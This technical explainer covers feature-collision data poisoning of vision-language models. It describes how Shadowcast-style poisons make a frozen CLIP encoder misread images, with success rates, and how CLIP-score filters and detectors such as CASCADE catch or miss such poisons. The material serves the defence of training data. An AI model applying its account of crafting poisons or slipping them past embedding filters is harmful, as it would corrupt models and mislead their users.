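# Image–caption embedding checks for finding feature-collision poisons in multimodal training data

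## What is a feature-collision poison, and why is its caption true?

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes an image and a question or instruction and answers in text. Developers train these models on captioned images, many of which come from web crawls or crowdworkers. Anyone who can add to the training data can therefore add examples meant to change how the trained model behaves, which security researchers call data poisoning.

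A feature-collision poison is a training image that an attacker has altered slightly so that an image encoder, the component that turns pixels into numbers, represents it like a picture of another concept. Its caption is true because people still see in the image what the caption describes. For example, the encoder can represent an altered, correctly captioned photograph of a low-fuel light on a dashboard like a photograph of a check-engine light. After training on a few dozen image–caption pairs like this, a model may answer a question about a check-engine light with advice to refuel.

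Reading the captions doesn't help a reviewer find these poisons, because the captions are correct. The mismatch is between the caption and the encoder's embedding of the image, and software can measure it. The simplest check embeds both the image and the caption, compares the embeddings, and discards pairs that match poorly. The choice of encoder strongly affects whether this check finds the poisons before training and how much good data it discards.

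### Encoders, embeddings and a frozen component

An image encoder is a neural network that takes a picture's pixels and returns a fixed-length list of numbers, often about a thousand of them. The list is the picture's embedding, and researchers loosely call the numbers in it features. It helps to think of an embedding as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. Pictures with similar content get arrows that point in similar directions, and the usual measure of agreement between two arrows u and v is their cosine similarity:

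cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The value is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The lengths of the arrows don't affect it.

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. CLIP is a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, that produce embeddings in the same space. They trained the two encoders together on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet. Each training step takes a batch of N pairs, computes the cosine similarity of every image with every text, and adjusts both encoders to raise the N similarities of the true pairs and lower the N² − N similarities of the wrong ones. Their batches held 32,768 pairs, which makes over a billion wrong pairings per step. After enough steps, the embedding of a photograph of a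 dog is close to the embedding of the words "a photo of a dog". The cosine similarity between an image embedding and a caption embedding from this type of model is called the CLIP score.

Many vision-language models use CLIP's image encoder. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built LLaVA by connecting this encoder to Vicuna, an open language model. A small trainable layer between them, the projection, converts image features into vectors that the language model can process as it does words. They first trained only the projection, on 595,000 image–caption pairs, and then trained the projection and the language model together on 158,000 examples of dialogue, description and reasoning about pictures. One example pairs a picture of people loading luggage into a black SUV in an underground garage with a question about what challenges they face. Training on such examples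 is called visual instruction tuning. The image encoder was frozen in both stages, meaning that its weights never changed.

That recipe, used by the models of 2023, is still in use. *OnceSelect* (2026), a paper on choosing data for instruction tuning, works with a frozen CLIP encoder and a two-layer projection. A frozen public encoder also gives an attacker a fixed target, because anyone can download it and compute in advance which features a picture will have during somebody else's training run.

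### Where the idea came from

The attack is older than vision-language models. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) used it against image classifiers, which assign each picture one label from a fixed list. The goal was to make a classifier mislabel one chosen picture, the "target", after training on data whose labels were all correct. The researchers took a picture from a different class, the "base", and altered it until the network's features for it nearly matched those for the target. A human labeller would still correctly give the altered picture the base label.

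Their first experiment used a frozen feature extractor and retrained only the final layer, on 900 pictures of dogs and 900 of fish. They ran it 1,099 times, each time with a different target and a single poison in the training set. The classifier mislabeled the target every time, with a median confidence of 99.6%, while accuracy on other pictures fell from 99.5% by an average of 0.2 percentage points. The final layer divides feature space with a flat boundary, and training rotated that boundary by an average of 23 degrees to put the poison on the base side. This moved the target to the base side too, because it was next to the poison in feature space.

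The perfect score is partly due to the set-up. The final layer had 2,048 weights to fit 1,801 examples, enough to fit them all exactly, and Shafahi and colleagues warn against expecting 100% in general.

In their second experiment, which is more instructive for defenders, they trained every layer of a small network, and a single poison stopped working. The network adjusted its early layers until the poison's features moved back among the base pictures, while the target stayed with its own class. The attack reached roughly 60% success only with about 50 poisons, each carrying a faint overlay of the target. Feature collision is strongest when the encoder is frozen, as it is in Liu and colleagues' visual instruction tuning.

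*Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu et al., 2019) extended the method, aiming to make poisons that work on classifiers the attacker has never seen. *MetaPoison* (2020) described feature collision as the dominant approach at the time to poisoning with correct labels, and proposed a different approach that works even on networks trained from random starting weights. *Shadowcast* (Xu, Yao et al., 2024) applied feature collision to vision-language models, where the label is a whole caption.

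### The collision as a geometric condition

Xu and colleagues distinguish two concepts. The original concept is the one whose pictures the poisoned model will misdescribe. The destination concept is the one it will describe instead. Write x_o for a picture of the original concept, x_d for a picture of the destination concept, x_p for the poison, and F for the target encoder, the image encoder of the model in training. The poison has to satisfy two conditions at once:

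- ‖x_p − x_d‖ is small, so that the poison looks like the destination picture;
- ‖F(x_p) − F(x_o)‖ is small, so that the encoder's features for the poison lie near those of the original picture.

A photograph that looks like a fuel gauge normally has the features of one. A poison can look like a fuel gauge but have the features of something else because an encoder is a very complicated nonlinear function, and a pixel change too small for people to notice can change its output a lot.

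To write the caption, Xu and colleagues had one model describe the unaltered destination picture, x_d, and a second model reword the description to name the destination concept plainly. Because the poison looks like x_d, the caption is true of what a viewer sees. One of their published examples pairs a picture of a car's instrument panel with a caption about a low-fuel light that signals the driver to fill up.

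During training on that example, the encoder converts the poison into features that resemble those of a check-engine light. The projection passes these features to the language model, whose weights shift to make "low fuel light" a likelier output for them. Nothing after the encoder receives the pixels. Since F(x_p) and F(x_o) nearly coincide, the projection and the language model receive nearly the same input for both images, and an update that changes the answer for one changes it for the other. When a user later uploads an unaltered photograph of a check-engine light, the model answers that the fuel is low. This happens without a hidden pattern in the user's photograph or special wording in the question.

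The poisoned pairs show and name the destination concept, but the model makes errors on the original concept, which need not be visible in any poisoned image or named in its caption. A developer worried about check-engine lights could therefore inspect every image with "check engine" in its caption and find no poisons.

Measuring the collision is also complicated because LLaVA and the CLIP score use different outputs of CLIP's image encoder. LLaVA uses a grid of features from the last layers, with one vector per region of the image, while the CLIP score uses a single vector that summarises the whole image. Both come from the same network, so a collision in one will probably appear in the other, but the geometric condition does not guarantee it.

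### How well Shadowcast worked

Xu and colleagues mostly attacked the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, a successor to LLaVA. They followed its official tuning procedure, with the encoder frozen, on a clean set of 3,500 pictures with detailed descriptions. They added between 5 and 200 poisons to this set, made against LLaVA-1.5's own encoder, and tried four tasks.

| Original concept | Destination concept | Kind of attack |
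|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | Joe Biden | Wrong label |
| Check-engine light | Low-fuel light | Wrong label |
| Junk food | Healthy, nutritious food | Misleading narrative |
| Children playing video games | Activities good for physical health | Misleading narrative |

For each task, they tested the tuned model on 200 new, unaltered pictures of the original concept. In the two label tasks, the attack succeeded if the answer named the destination concept and did not mention the original. With 30 poisons (under 1% of the data), the attack succeeded more than 60% of the time. With 50 (about 1.4%), it succeeded over 95% of the time for Trump-to-Biden and over 80% for the warning lights.

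In the narrative tasks, a reply can call a hamburger healthy without using any fixed phrase, so Xu and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo to judge the replies. Its judgments matched those of human raters in 99% of the cases they compared. In one of these tasks, even the clean model described video games as beneficial for physical health for about half of the test pictures, so the attack partly reinforced a tendency the model already had.

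The poisoned models scored about as well as the clean one on VizWiz and GQA, two standard tests of visual question answering. A developer who checks only such scores after training would miss the poison, which is a good reason to check the data beforehand. Compressing the images did not reliably remove the poison either. The attack still worked in three of the four tasks when Xu and colleagues saved every training image as a JPEG before training.

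These results have several limits. The models date from 2023, and the clean set had only 3,500 general descriptions, presumably with too few dashboards to counteract the poisons. A model trained on a larger set with many correctly described check-engine lights might resist 50 poisons much better. Xu and colleagues also did not test any detection method, and they leave defences to future work. They did find that poisons made with a different model's encoder generally still had some effect.

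Their claim that the poisons escape human inspection has weaker support than the success rates. The eleven people in the human evaluation rated the models' answers for coherence and relevance, but were not asked to identify poisoned images. In *CBV*, Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) re-created the attack as a baseline for their own and reported visible noise in the resulting images, especially in plain backgrounds. However, they used the same limit on pixel changes for all the older methods, and that limit may differ from the original attack's.

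Newer experiments have had mixed results. Guo and colleagues got Shadowcast to succeed 56 to 66% of the time on four models, including the more recent Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with 5% of the data poisoned. Their task was different, since the attack had to make the model describe people as dogs when the test picture carried a hidden trigger. In *DPOison-VL*, Jian and Yang (2026) tried feature collision on Qwen3-VL-2B during preference tuning, a later stage of training in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. It mostly failed, with success rates of 12.5%, 1.8% and 2.2% on three tasks. The first task used Shadowcast's own pictures of Trump and Biden at a poison rate of 2%, higher than the rate that had produced over 95% success in instruction tuning. Some of the gap may arise because researchers do not always tune a rival method as carefully as their own. Still, the 2024 figures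 come from one stage of training and should not be assumed to hold at others without a test.

*The Alignment Illusion* (2025) applies feature collision beyond question answering, to the reward models that score image generators' output during training. This attack also exploits a frozen vision-language encoder.

### True captions and false ones

A cruder way to poison image–text data is to write a plainly wrong caption. Carlini and Terzis did this to CLIP-type models in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*. They picked a picture and a false label, such as "basketball", and added copies of the picture to the training data with various captions about basketball. With three such pairs among 3 million, the trained model gave that picture the false label 40% of the time. This figure is not comparable with Shadowcast's because it concerns a single picture rather than every picture of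 a concept, and Carlini and Terzis trained the encoders on the poisoned data.

A person who looks at a mismatched-caption poison can see the problem at once, so the attack relies on nobody checking the millions of pairs in a web crawl. Instruction-tuning sets are far smaller and of higher quality, which makes a human check at least feasible. Xu and colleagues give this as their reason for requiring captions that match the images.

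The literature usually calls false-caption poisons "dirty-label" and true-caption ones "clean-label", but the usage is not settled. Xu and colleagues call Shadowcast clean-label because image and text match. Guo and colleagues file the same attack under dirty-label, on the grounds that the attacker writes the text; for them a clean-label attack must leave the existing captions of a dataset alone and change only pixels. Both descriptions of Shadowcast are accurate. For detection, the useful question is whether the caption is true of the visible picture, and by that test Shadowcast's captions are true, if rather insistent. (The one for a healthy meal goes on at some length about fibre and amino acids.)

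This difference affects what an embedding check can detect. If the caption is false, any competent pair of encoders has a fair chance of detecting the mismatch, as a person would. A feature-collision poison has no visible mismatch. Its image and caption disagree only in the features of the target encoder and any other encoders that the same pixel changes disturb. An independent encoder that represents the image as people see it will match the image to its caption, so the check will let the pair through.

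### Counting what a filter catches

Four measures describe how well a filter works, and a hypothetical example illustrates all four. The training set is the size of Shadowcast's, with 3,500 clean pairs and 50 poisons. The filter removes 215 pairs, 40 of them poisons and 175 clean.

Poison recall is the share of poisons that the filter removes, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The clean false positive rate is the share of clean pairs that it removes, here 175 of 3,500, or 5%. Precision is the share of removed pairs that were poisons, here 40 of 215, or about 19%. Precision is low even though the other two rates look good, and it falls further as poisons become rarer. With 5 poisons instead of 50 and the same two rates, it would be about 2%.

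All three numbers change when the defender moves the cutoff below which pairs are removed. The fourth measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), does not depend on any one cutoff. It is the probability that the filter scores a randomly drawn poison as more suspicious than a randomly drawn clean pair. In the example there are 50 × 3,500 = 175,000 ways to draw one of each, and an AUROC of 0.9 would mean that the poison scores as more suspicious in 157,500 of them. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. A filter with a high AUROC can still have poor recall at the strict cutoffs a developer could realistically use, because AUROC averages over lenient cutoffs as well. Values below 0.5 occur when a filter tends to rank poisons as cleaner than clean pairs, which is a real possibility when the attacker's captions are better than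 typical web captions.

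## How does an embedding check score an image and its caption?

An embedding check gives each image–caption pair a score, such as the CLIP score, and acts on the pairs that score low. The defender can run it on a whole dataset before training, without knowing which concepts an attacker has chosen.

### From a pair to a score

With CLIP as the scoring encoder, the check has six steps.

1. Encode the image. The encoder cuts the picture into square patches, turns each patch into a vector and adds one more vector, the class token, which belongs to no patch. The vectors exchange information in every layer, and by the end the class token summarises the whole picture. A projection layer (a single matrix multiplication) then carries it into the space that images and text share, as *The CLIP Model is Secretly an Image-to-Prompt Converter* (2023) sets out.
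2. Encode the caption. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and puts a marker at each end. Radford and colleagues use the text encoder's output at the end marker to represent the whole text, and project it into the same space.
3. Normalise both embeddings by dividing each one by its length, so that every vector has length 1. A toy embedding of (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8).
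4. Multiply the matching entries and add the results. For vectors of length 1, this dot product is the cosine. If the caption's normalised embedding is (0.8, 0.6), the score is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96.
5. Rank all the pairs by score, or choose a cutoff and mark every pair below it.
6. Delete the marked pairs, or send them to a person for review.

Real scores are much lower than the one in the toy example. CLIP's cosines for good captions are usually around 0.3, because CLIP is trained only to score the true caption higher than the wrong ones. A score therefore means little on its own, and a cutoff that suits one encoder may not suit another. Some papers report the cosine distance, 1 minus the cosine, which reverses the ranking.

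Removing the lowest-scoring 5% of pairs determines in advance how much data is lost, while the loss from a fixed cutoff of 0.24 depends on how good the captions are. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities Fail to Tango*, argue against relying on any single cutoff because the scores of clean and poisoned pairs overlap heavily. They sort pairs into confidently clean, confidently poisoned and ambiguous, then apply a second test only to the ambiguous ones. They designed this method for poisons with replaced captions.

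*Better Safe than Sorry* (2023) describes a method that sets the boundary from the data. It fits overlapping bell curves to the scores and counts a pair as safe only if its probability of belonging to the highest-scoring curve is above 0.9. The scores come from the CLIP model that the developer is training, early in training. A developer could fit the same curves to scores from a finished encoder, but with only a few dozen poisons in the data, the lower curve would mostly describe badly captioned clean pairs.

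### What the target encoder should report

A short calculation predicts the score of a feature-collision poison when the defender uses the target encoder. Let p be the normalised image embedding of the poison, o that of the original-concept picture it imitates, and c that of any caption. Suppose that p lies within distance η of o. The two pictures' scores against the caption are p · c and o · c, and they differ by

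|p · c − o · c| = |(p − o) · c| ≤ ‖p − o‖ ‖c‖ ≤ η

The first inequality holds because a dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). The second holds because c has length 1.

*Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) uses the same step to compare one picture's scores under two versions of an encoder. The step also works for two pictures under one encoder, because the algebra does not depend on where the two image vectors come from. The theorem also covers unnormalised embeddings. If two of these are a distance d apart, their scores differ by at most 2d divided by the length of the longer one. This is useful because attackers usually measure the collision on raw features.

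The bound holds for every caption, including the poison's own. The altered photograph of a low-fuel light should therefore score about as low against "a low-fuel warning light" as a photograph of a check-engine light would, and about as high against "a check-engine light". The defender doesn't have the original picture and so can't compute η, but can measure the low score without knowing η.

The prediction is useful only when η is small. Suppose the caption would score 0.18 on the original picture and the cutoff is 0.24. The filter is then certain to remove the poison if η is below 0.06. Schlarmann and colleagues convert between distance and cosine for normalised vectors using η² = 2 − 2 cos(p, o), so an η of 0.06 corresponds to a cosine of about 0.998 between the two pictures, which is a very tight collision. At a cosine of 0.98, η is 0.2, and the bound allows the poison any score between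 −0.02 and 0.38.

The bound describes the worst case, in which the difference between the two image vectors points exactly along the caption's vector. Most directions in a space of several hundred dimensions are nearly perpendicular to any given caption's vector, so a looser collision may well produce a low score too. A defender shouldn't rely on this too heavily, though, because an incomplete collision can leave the poison's embedding partway between the original picture and the destination picture, which is the one the caption fits.

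It is also hard to judge whether a given η is small. *Sim-CLIP* (2024), a paper on making CLIP's image encoder resistant to altered pictures, warns that the distance between a picture and its altered version can be almost indistinguishable from the distance between unrelated classes. It recommends cosine similarity instead, but for normalised vectors the conversion above makes distance and cosine interchangeable. Researchers who report η for their own poisons would do better to compare it with the distances between ordinary photographs of the same concept.

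If the alteration does not affect an encoder, the poison's embedding stays close to that of the unaltered destination picture. By the same inequality, the caption's score with the poison then stays close to its score with that picture, which is a normal score for a true caption.

### Four kinds of pair, two scorers

The table applies both predictions to one example. The cosines are invented for illustration, on roughly the scale that CLIP produces.

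| Pair | Image and caption | Target encoder | Unaffected independent encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pair | Low-fuel light; "a low-fuel warning light" | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Noisy caption | Low-fuel light; "day three of our road trip" | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Mismatched-caption poison | Check-engine light; "a low-fuel warning light" | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Feature-collision poison | Altered low-fuel light; "a low-fuel warning light" | 0.19 | 0.31 |

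With a cutoff of 0.24, filtering with the target encoder removes both poisons and the harmless road-trip picture. Filtering with the independent encoder removes the road-trip picture and the mismatched-caption poison but keeps the feature-collision poison, which scores almost the same as the clean pair.

The two poisons score nearly the same in the target encoder's column because that encoder represents them as nearly the same pair, the features of a check-engine light with a caption about fuel. An encoder that represents pictures as people see them is the worse filter for feature-collision poisons, though not for false captions.

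A defender can't distinguish a feature-collision poison from caption noise using only low scores from the target encoder. Comparing those scores with an independent encoder's can separate the two, at least in the ideal case, so a defender could look for pairs that the target encoder ranks low and the independent encoder ranks high. Comparing ranks is safer than comparing raw cosines because different models use different scales.

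Schlarmann and colleagues' encoder might avoid the problem of scales. They retrained CLIP's image encoder so that its features for an altered image stay close to the original encoder's features for the unaltered one, and they left the text encoder unchanged. Scores from the two image encoders are therefore roughly comparable, so a pair that scores much lower with the original encoder would stand out. But they designed the new encoder to protect models in use, and it only partly resists alterations, so it would need to be tested for screening data.

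A defender's second scorer can have different weights and still not be fully independent of the original CLIP. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), a study of CLIP-based data filtering, points out that some open-source versions of CLIP were trained on LAION, a web dataset whose makers filtered it with the original CLIP.

For this type of poison, human reviewers need to be told to treat an encoder's mistake as grounds for suspicion. Otherwise, a reviewer who sees a flagged picture of a fuel light with a caption about a fuel light will probably restore the pair, correctly assuming that the encoder made a mistake. Encoders make mistakes on many innocent pictures too, which is another reason to have a second score.

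Text inside a picture can also make the score misleading. *The Devil is in the Details* (2023), a paper on filtering web data, reports that CLIP recognizes such text well. A picture that contains words from its caption can therefore score very high even if the words do not describe what it shows. The paper proposes flipping each picture left to right before scoring, which makes the text hard for CLIP to recognize but leaves the rest of the content intact. A feature collision might not survive the flip, so a check that depends on the target encoder's error should also score the picture as it will appear in training, with the same resolution and cropping.

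### The score and the model use different features

The bound applies to the pooled vector used to compute the CLIP score, not to the grid of features that LLaVA models take as input. LLaVA-1.5, for example, uses the version of CLIP's large image encoder that takes pictures of 336 by 336 pixels (Liu, Li and colleagues, *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023). The encoder divides each picture into 576 patches and returns 1,024 numbers for each, according to *X-LLaVA* (2024). These patch vectors come from the second-to-last of the encoder's 24 layers, according to *Representation Dynamics Reveal Semantic Saliency and Similarity for Visual Token Pruning* (2026). LLaVA-1.5 passes them through its own projection to the language model, without the class token. The CLIP score uses only the class token, taken from the last layer and passed through a different projection.

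The choice of layer goes back to the original LLaVA. Liu and colleagues compared the last two layers on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, and got 90.92% accuracy with features from the second-to-last layer and 89.96% with features from the last. They suggest that the last layer may capture more global and abstract properties, and the layer before it more local detail.

A tight collision in the patch vectors should still affect the CLIP score. The last layer computes the final class token from the previous layer's outputs, so if all 576 patch vectors match those of the original picture, only the class token's own value from that previous layer can differ. Real collisions are imperfect, and the last layer and CLIP's projection can enlarge or shrink the remaining difference. The effect also depends on the layer at which the attacker measured the collision, which Xu and colleagues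 do not name in their main text.

An experiment by Schlarmann and colleagues suggests that the class token and the patch vectors tend to move together. They retrained CLIP's image encoder by constraining only the class token, and this substantially protected LLaVA-1.5, even though LLaVA reads the patch vectors. On a standard captioning test, attacking the pictures lowered the model's score from 115.5 to 4.0 with the original encoder, and from 102.4 to 57.1 with a retrained one. Constraining all the vectors brought no further improvement. This evidence is indirect because retraining changes the whole network, whereas a poison is one picture in a network that stays fixed.

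A defender who tries to avoid the problem by averaging raw patch–caption cosines is unlikely to get a sensible score, because CLIP's patch vectors are poorly suited to direct comparison with a caption. Shin, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Ask the LLM*, projected each patch into the shared space and computed its cosine with a user's question. When LLaVA-1.5 answered using only the 128 patches, out of 576, that matched the question best, it scored 1.5 out of 100 on POPE, a test of whether an object is present in a picture. With the 128 that matched worst, it scored 86.9, slightly above its score with all the patches. They connect this reversal with earlier work on how CLIP pools a picture into one vector.

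*Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (2025) introduces a more elaborate method, OTCCLIP, which finds the best overall match between the whole set of patches and the whole set of caption tokens, giving more weight to regions that agree. The paper claims that this separates poisoned pairs better than a single cosine does. However, OTCCLIP trains the patch and token features as part of training CLIP itself, so a defender with a frozen encoder can't simply adopt it.

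In other designs, the score covers even less of the model's input. *Script* (2025) notes that LLaVA-NeXT, the successor to LLaVA-1.5, keeps the same image encoder. But LLaVA-NeXT processes up to five views of a picture, giving the language model up to 2,880 patch vectors. A CLIP score for the whole picture, shrunk to fit the encoder, covers at most one of those views.

*From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026) proposes feeding the language model features from every fourth layer of the encoder. Chen, Lin and colleagues write in *Rethinking Visual Layer Selection in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) that earlier research suggests shallow layers hold fine visual detail and deep layers are closer to the meaning of text. They add that most developers choose layers by rule of thumb. A developer using the check therefore has to look up which layers their model uses.

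### Models without a matching text encoder

Some vision-language models, such as Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model from 2025, don't expose a CLIP-style text encoder paired with their image encoder. Shin and colleagues therefore had to drop the part of their method that compares images with text when they used this model. For the same reason, a defender can't compute a CLIP score in the model's own feature space.

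The gap matters in practice because Guo and colleagues got Shadowcast to work on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, among other models. A defender can still score the data with another CLIP-style encoder pair, but that pair is an independent scorer, so the prediction for the target encoder no longer applies.

Not all models that have moved on from CLIP have this problem. *Script* describes a video model that uses SigLIP, a later image encoder that has its own text encoder. But a matching text encoder helps only if earlier training hasn't changed the image encoder's weights. Otherwise, the text encoder matches a version that the model no longer uses.

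### Captions longer than the text encoder accepts

Radford and colleagues capped the input to CLIP's text encoder at 76 tokens, and *Multimodal Remote Sensing Scene Classification Using VLMs and Dual-Cross Attention Networks* (2024) gives the maximum for the pretrained encoder as 77. The start and end markers take up two of these, which leaves room for perhaps 60 English words. Software has to cut off any text beyond the token limit.

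Many web captions fit within the limit, but instruction-tuning answers often don't. Liu and colleagues print a detailed description of a picture of luggage and an SUV. Its first three sentences total 62 words, which nearly fill the limit once punctuation is counted, and the description continues after them. A false statement past the limit would not change the score.

The limit affects both poisoned and clean pairs. The score reflects the words "low fuel" in a Shadowcast caption only if they come early enough. If they follow a long description of the dashboard, CLIP compares the picture with that description, which fits a check-engine light nearly as well. A defender can split long captions into sentences and score each one, but must then decide how to handle sentences that describe nothing visible, such as a remark that the travellers face a challenge.

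Researchers have also trained CLIP-style encoders that accept longer texts. These can encode the whole answer, which should help with false statements near the end. For feature collisions, the benefit depends on the image encoder. If the researchers changed it while extending the text encoder, it is similar but not identical to the target encoder, and the poison may not collide in it.

In principle, a defender could train a new text encoder to match the frozen target encoder. This would address both limits on caption length and missing text encoders, and the new encoder could also learn to match the patch vectors that the language model reads. Training it would require a large set of captioned images that the defender already trusts.

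### Concepts that lie close together

A perfect collision produces a low score only if the caption fits the original concept badly. In the table, the fuel caption loses 0.13 when the check-engine light replaces the fuel light. This may overstate the drop for two small symbols on similar dashboards. Poisoned food images are probably harder to catch. Suppose a caption about a healthy meal scores 0.29 on a picture of that meal and 0.25 on a hamburger. A poison with exactly the hamburger's features would score 0.25 and pass a cutoff of 0.24, even though η is zero.

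The wording of the caption can widen or narrow this gap. Xu and colleagues' captions begin as descriptions of particular pictures, so one for a healthy meal may name vegetables that are not in the hamburger photograph. These details should lower the score in the target encoder if they come early enough to fit within the text encoder's input limit. The passages about protein and amino acids describe nothing visible, so they probably do little to distinguish one plate of food from another.

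## How well does the check catch captions that are false?

*Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2022) proposed the first embedding check, a filter called a pre-training defence. It was designed to stop the mismatched-caption poisoning attack proposed in the same paper.

They used CLIP as an image search engine, which takes a description and returns the pictures with the closest embeddings. They fine-tuned it on about 160,000 image–caption pairs, plus 125 poisoned pairs that matched captions about sheep with photographs of aeroplanes. Afterwards, 94% of searches using new captions about sheep returned an aeroplane in the first ten results.

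The filter computes the cosine distance between each image and its caption, using a different version of CLIP from the one in training. Distances centred on about 0.75 for clean pairs and about 0.85 for poisoned pairs, which correspond to CLIP scores of 0.25 and 0.15. Yang and colleagues removed every pair with a distance above 0.80 and trained again. After that, only 1.6% of the sheep captions returned an aeroplane in the first ten results. Ordinary searches found the right picture in the first ten 97.0% of the time, compared with 97.1% for a clean model.

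These figures describe the trained model. Yang and colleagues do not report the filter's poison recall or its false positive rate on clean data, so it is unclear how much good data the cutoff removed. They suggest hand-labelling a random sample of the data to choose the cutoff. At their poison rate of 0.08%, a sample of 1,000 pairs would contain less than one poison on average, so a developer would mostly learn how clean pairs score.

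### Why a high AUROC can come with a high cost

Chen and colleagues tested the plain CLIP score on a larger scale, as a baseline for their own detector, CASCADE. Their data came from CC3M, a set of about 3.3 million captioned web images, and they poisoned 0.5% of the data. Most of their nine attacks are backdoors, in which the attacker adds a trigger, such as a small patch or a faint pattern, to randomly chosen images and gives them captions like "a photo of a banana". The trained model then classifies any picture with the trigger as a banana.

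The CLIP score had a high mean AUROC across the nine attacks (0.9614), but a cutoff that caught every poison also removed 45.84% of the clean pairs on average. At that rate, filtering all of CC3M would discard about 1.5 million clean pairs to remove 16,500 poisons.

Both numbers can be right because one is an average and the other depends on a single pair. For each poison, let f be the share of clean pairs that score even lower than it does. Ignoring ties,

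AUROC = 1 − (the mean of f over all poisons)

false positive rate at full recall = the largest f of any poison

For BadNets, a backdoor with a visible patch, the AUROC was 0.9964 and the false positive rate at full recall was 34.11%. Both figures would hold if 99% of the poisons scored higher than only 0.02% of the clean pairs, and the other 1% scored higher than 34.11% of them. On average, 0.36% of the clean pairs would then score below a poison, which gives the reported AUROC. The filter would catch 99% of the poisons while removing only 0.02% of the clean pairs, but catching the rest would raise that to 34.11%.

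Some false captions probably score well because they are partly true by accident. For example, an attacker who picks random images for a caption about fruit will sometimes pick one with fruit in it. Yang and colleagues noticed a related effect when they tried to link other captions to photographs of people. Many pictures filed under "chair" or "monitor" also had people in them. Vague captions on clean pairs also make the scores of clean and poisoned pairs overlap, because they can score lower than a false caption that happens to fit.

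| Attack | CLIP score: AUROC | CLIP score: clean pairs lost at full recall | CASCADE: AUROC | CASCADE: clean pairs lost at full recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.9964 | 34.11% | 0.9999 | 3.54% |
| Blended | 0.9948 | 29.11% | 0.9999 | 3.20% |
| Trojan | 0.9967 | 32.69% | 0.9999 | 4.05% |
| ISSBA | 0.9953 | 55.86% | 0.9999 | 3.71% |
| Label-consistent | 0.7864 | 40.26% | 0.9453 | 11.51% |
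| WaNet | 0.9936 | 49.01% | 0.9999 | 3.63% |
| mmPoison (Yang and colleagues' attack) | 0.9915 | 55.14% | 0.9999 | 3.77% |
| BadCLIP | 0.9010 | 64.77% | 0.9358 | 15.44% |
| SIG | 0.9965 | 51.60% | 0.9999 | 3.22% |
| Mean | 0.9614 | 45.84% | 0.9867 | 5.79% |

Full recall is a reasonable demand because a few surviving poisons can be enough for an attack to work. In *CleanCLIP*, Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023) trained CLIP on 3 million pairs with different numbers of BadNets poisons. The backdoor worked 99.9% of the time with 1,500 poisons and 95.3% of the time with 75. A filter with 95% recall would reduce 1,500 poisons to 75 and hardly weaken the attack.

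The two formulas can also be used to check published results, because the largest f can't be smaller than the mean. The figures for the CLIP score and CASCADE pass this check, but two of the figures for DAO fail it. DAO, CASCADE's closest competitor in the comparison, is an outlier detector that *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) applied to this problem. For DAO on the Blended attack, Chen and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.845, which implies a mean f of 15.5%, but their false positive rate at full recall, which is the largest f, is only 3.33%. The BadNets figures conflict in the same way, so comparisons between CASCADE and DAO need some caution.

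### The attack that leaves captions alone

The CLIP score's AUROC falls to 0.7864 on the label-consistent attack. This attack, first designed for image classifiers, adds the trigger only to pictures that already belong to the class the attacker wants the model to predict, so no label has to change.

The attack has to be adapted for CLIP, which trains on captions rather than class labels. Bansal and colleagues put the trigger on 1,500 images whose captions already contained the word "banana" and left those captions unchanged, so the images and captions still match. Huang and colleagues define a clean-label attack on CLIP in the same way. Bansal and colleagues also tried a detector that looks for pairs the model learns suspiciously fast. It found 65% of the BadNets poisons but only 3 of the 1,500 label-consistent ones, which they attribute to the matching captions.

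Chen and colleagues do not explain how they adapted the attack. They cite Bansal and colleagues for their attack settings, and the fall in AUROC would be expected if they also left true captions in place. Both papers report that the attack succeeded 83.58% of the time without any defence, but the exact match is odd because one model classified about 19% of ordinary test pictures correctly and the other about 58%. In Chen and colleagues' general description, the attacker replaces the original captions with false ones, and they mention no exception for this attack. Keeping true captions at a poison rate of 0.5% would also have required about 16,500 captions mentioning bananas if they used all of CC3M.

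The false positive rate of 40.26% at full recall is also puzzling. It means that every label-consistent poison scored lower than about 60% of the clean pairs, but if the captions were true and the pictures nearly intact, some poisons should have scored close to the top. The trigger may have lowered all the poisons' scores, for instance by covering part of each picture. Whatever the reason, 0.7864 is a poor guide to how the check performs on true captions in general, and an even poorer guide to how it performs on feature collisions, which none of the nine attacks use.

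### CASCADE's first stage: what could a caption have scored?

A low CLIP score can mean that the caption is wrong or that the image is one for which even good captions score low. CASCADE's first stage tries to separate the two. It takes the image embedding and passes it through part of an image-captioning model, which converts it into a text embedding. This generated embedding stands in for a caption that fits the picture. CASCADE then computes two cosines, one between the image and its actual caption and one between the image and the generated embedding, and takes the absolute difference:

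Δ = |cos(image, generated text) − cos(image, actual caption)|

In an invented example, two pairs both have a CLIP score of 0.22. For the first image, the generated embedding scores 0.25, so Δ is 0.03 and the caption fits about as well as expected. For the second, the generated embedding scores 0.34, so Δ is 0.12 and the caption looks wrong. Because the formula uses an absolute value, a caption that fits much better than the generated embedding also looks suspicious.

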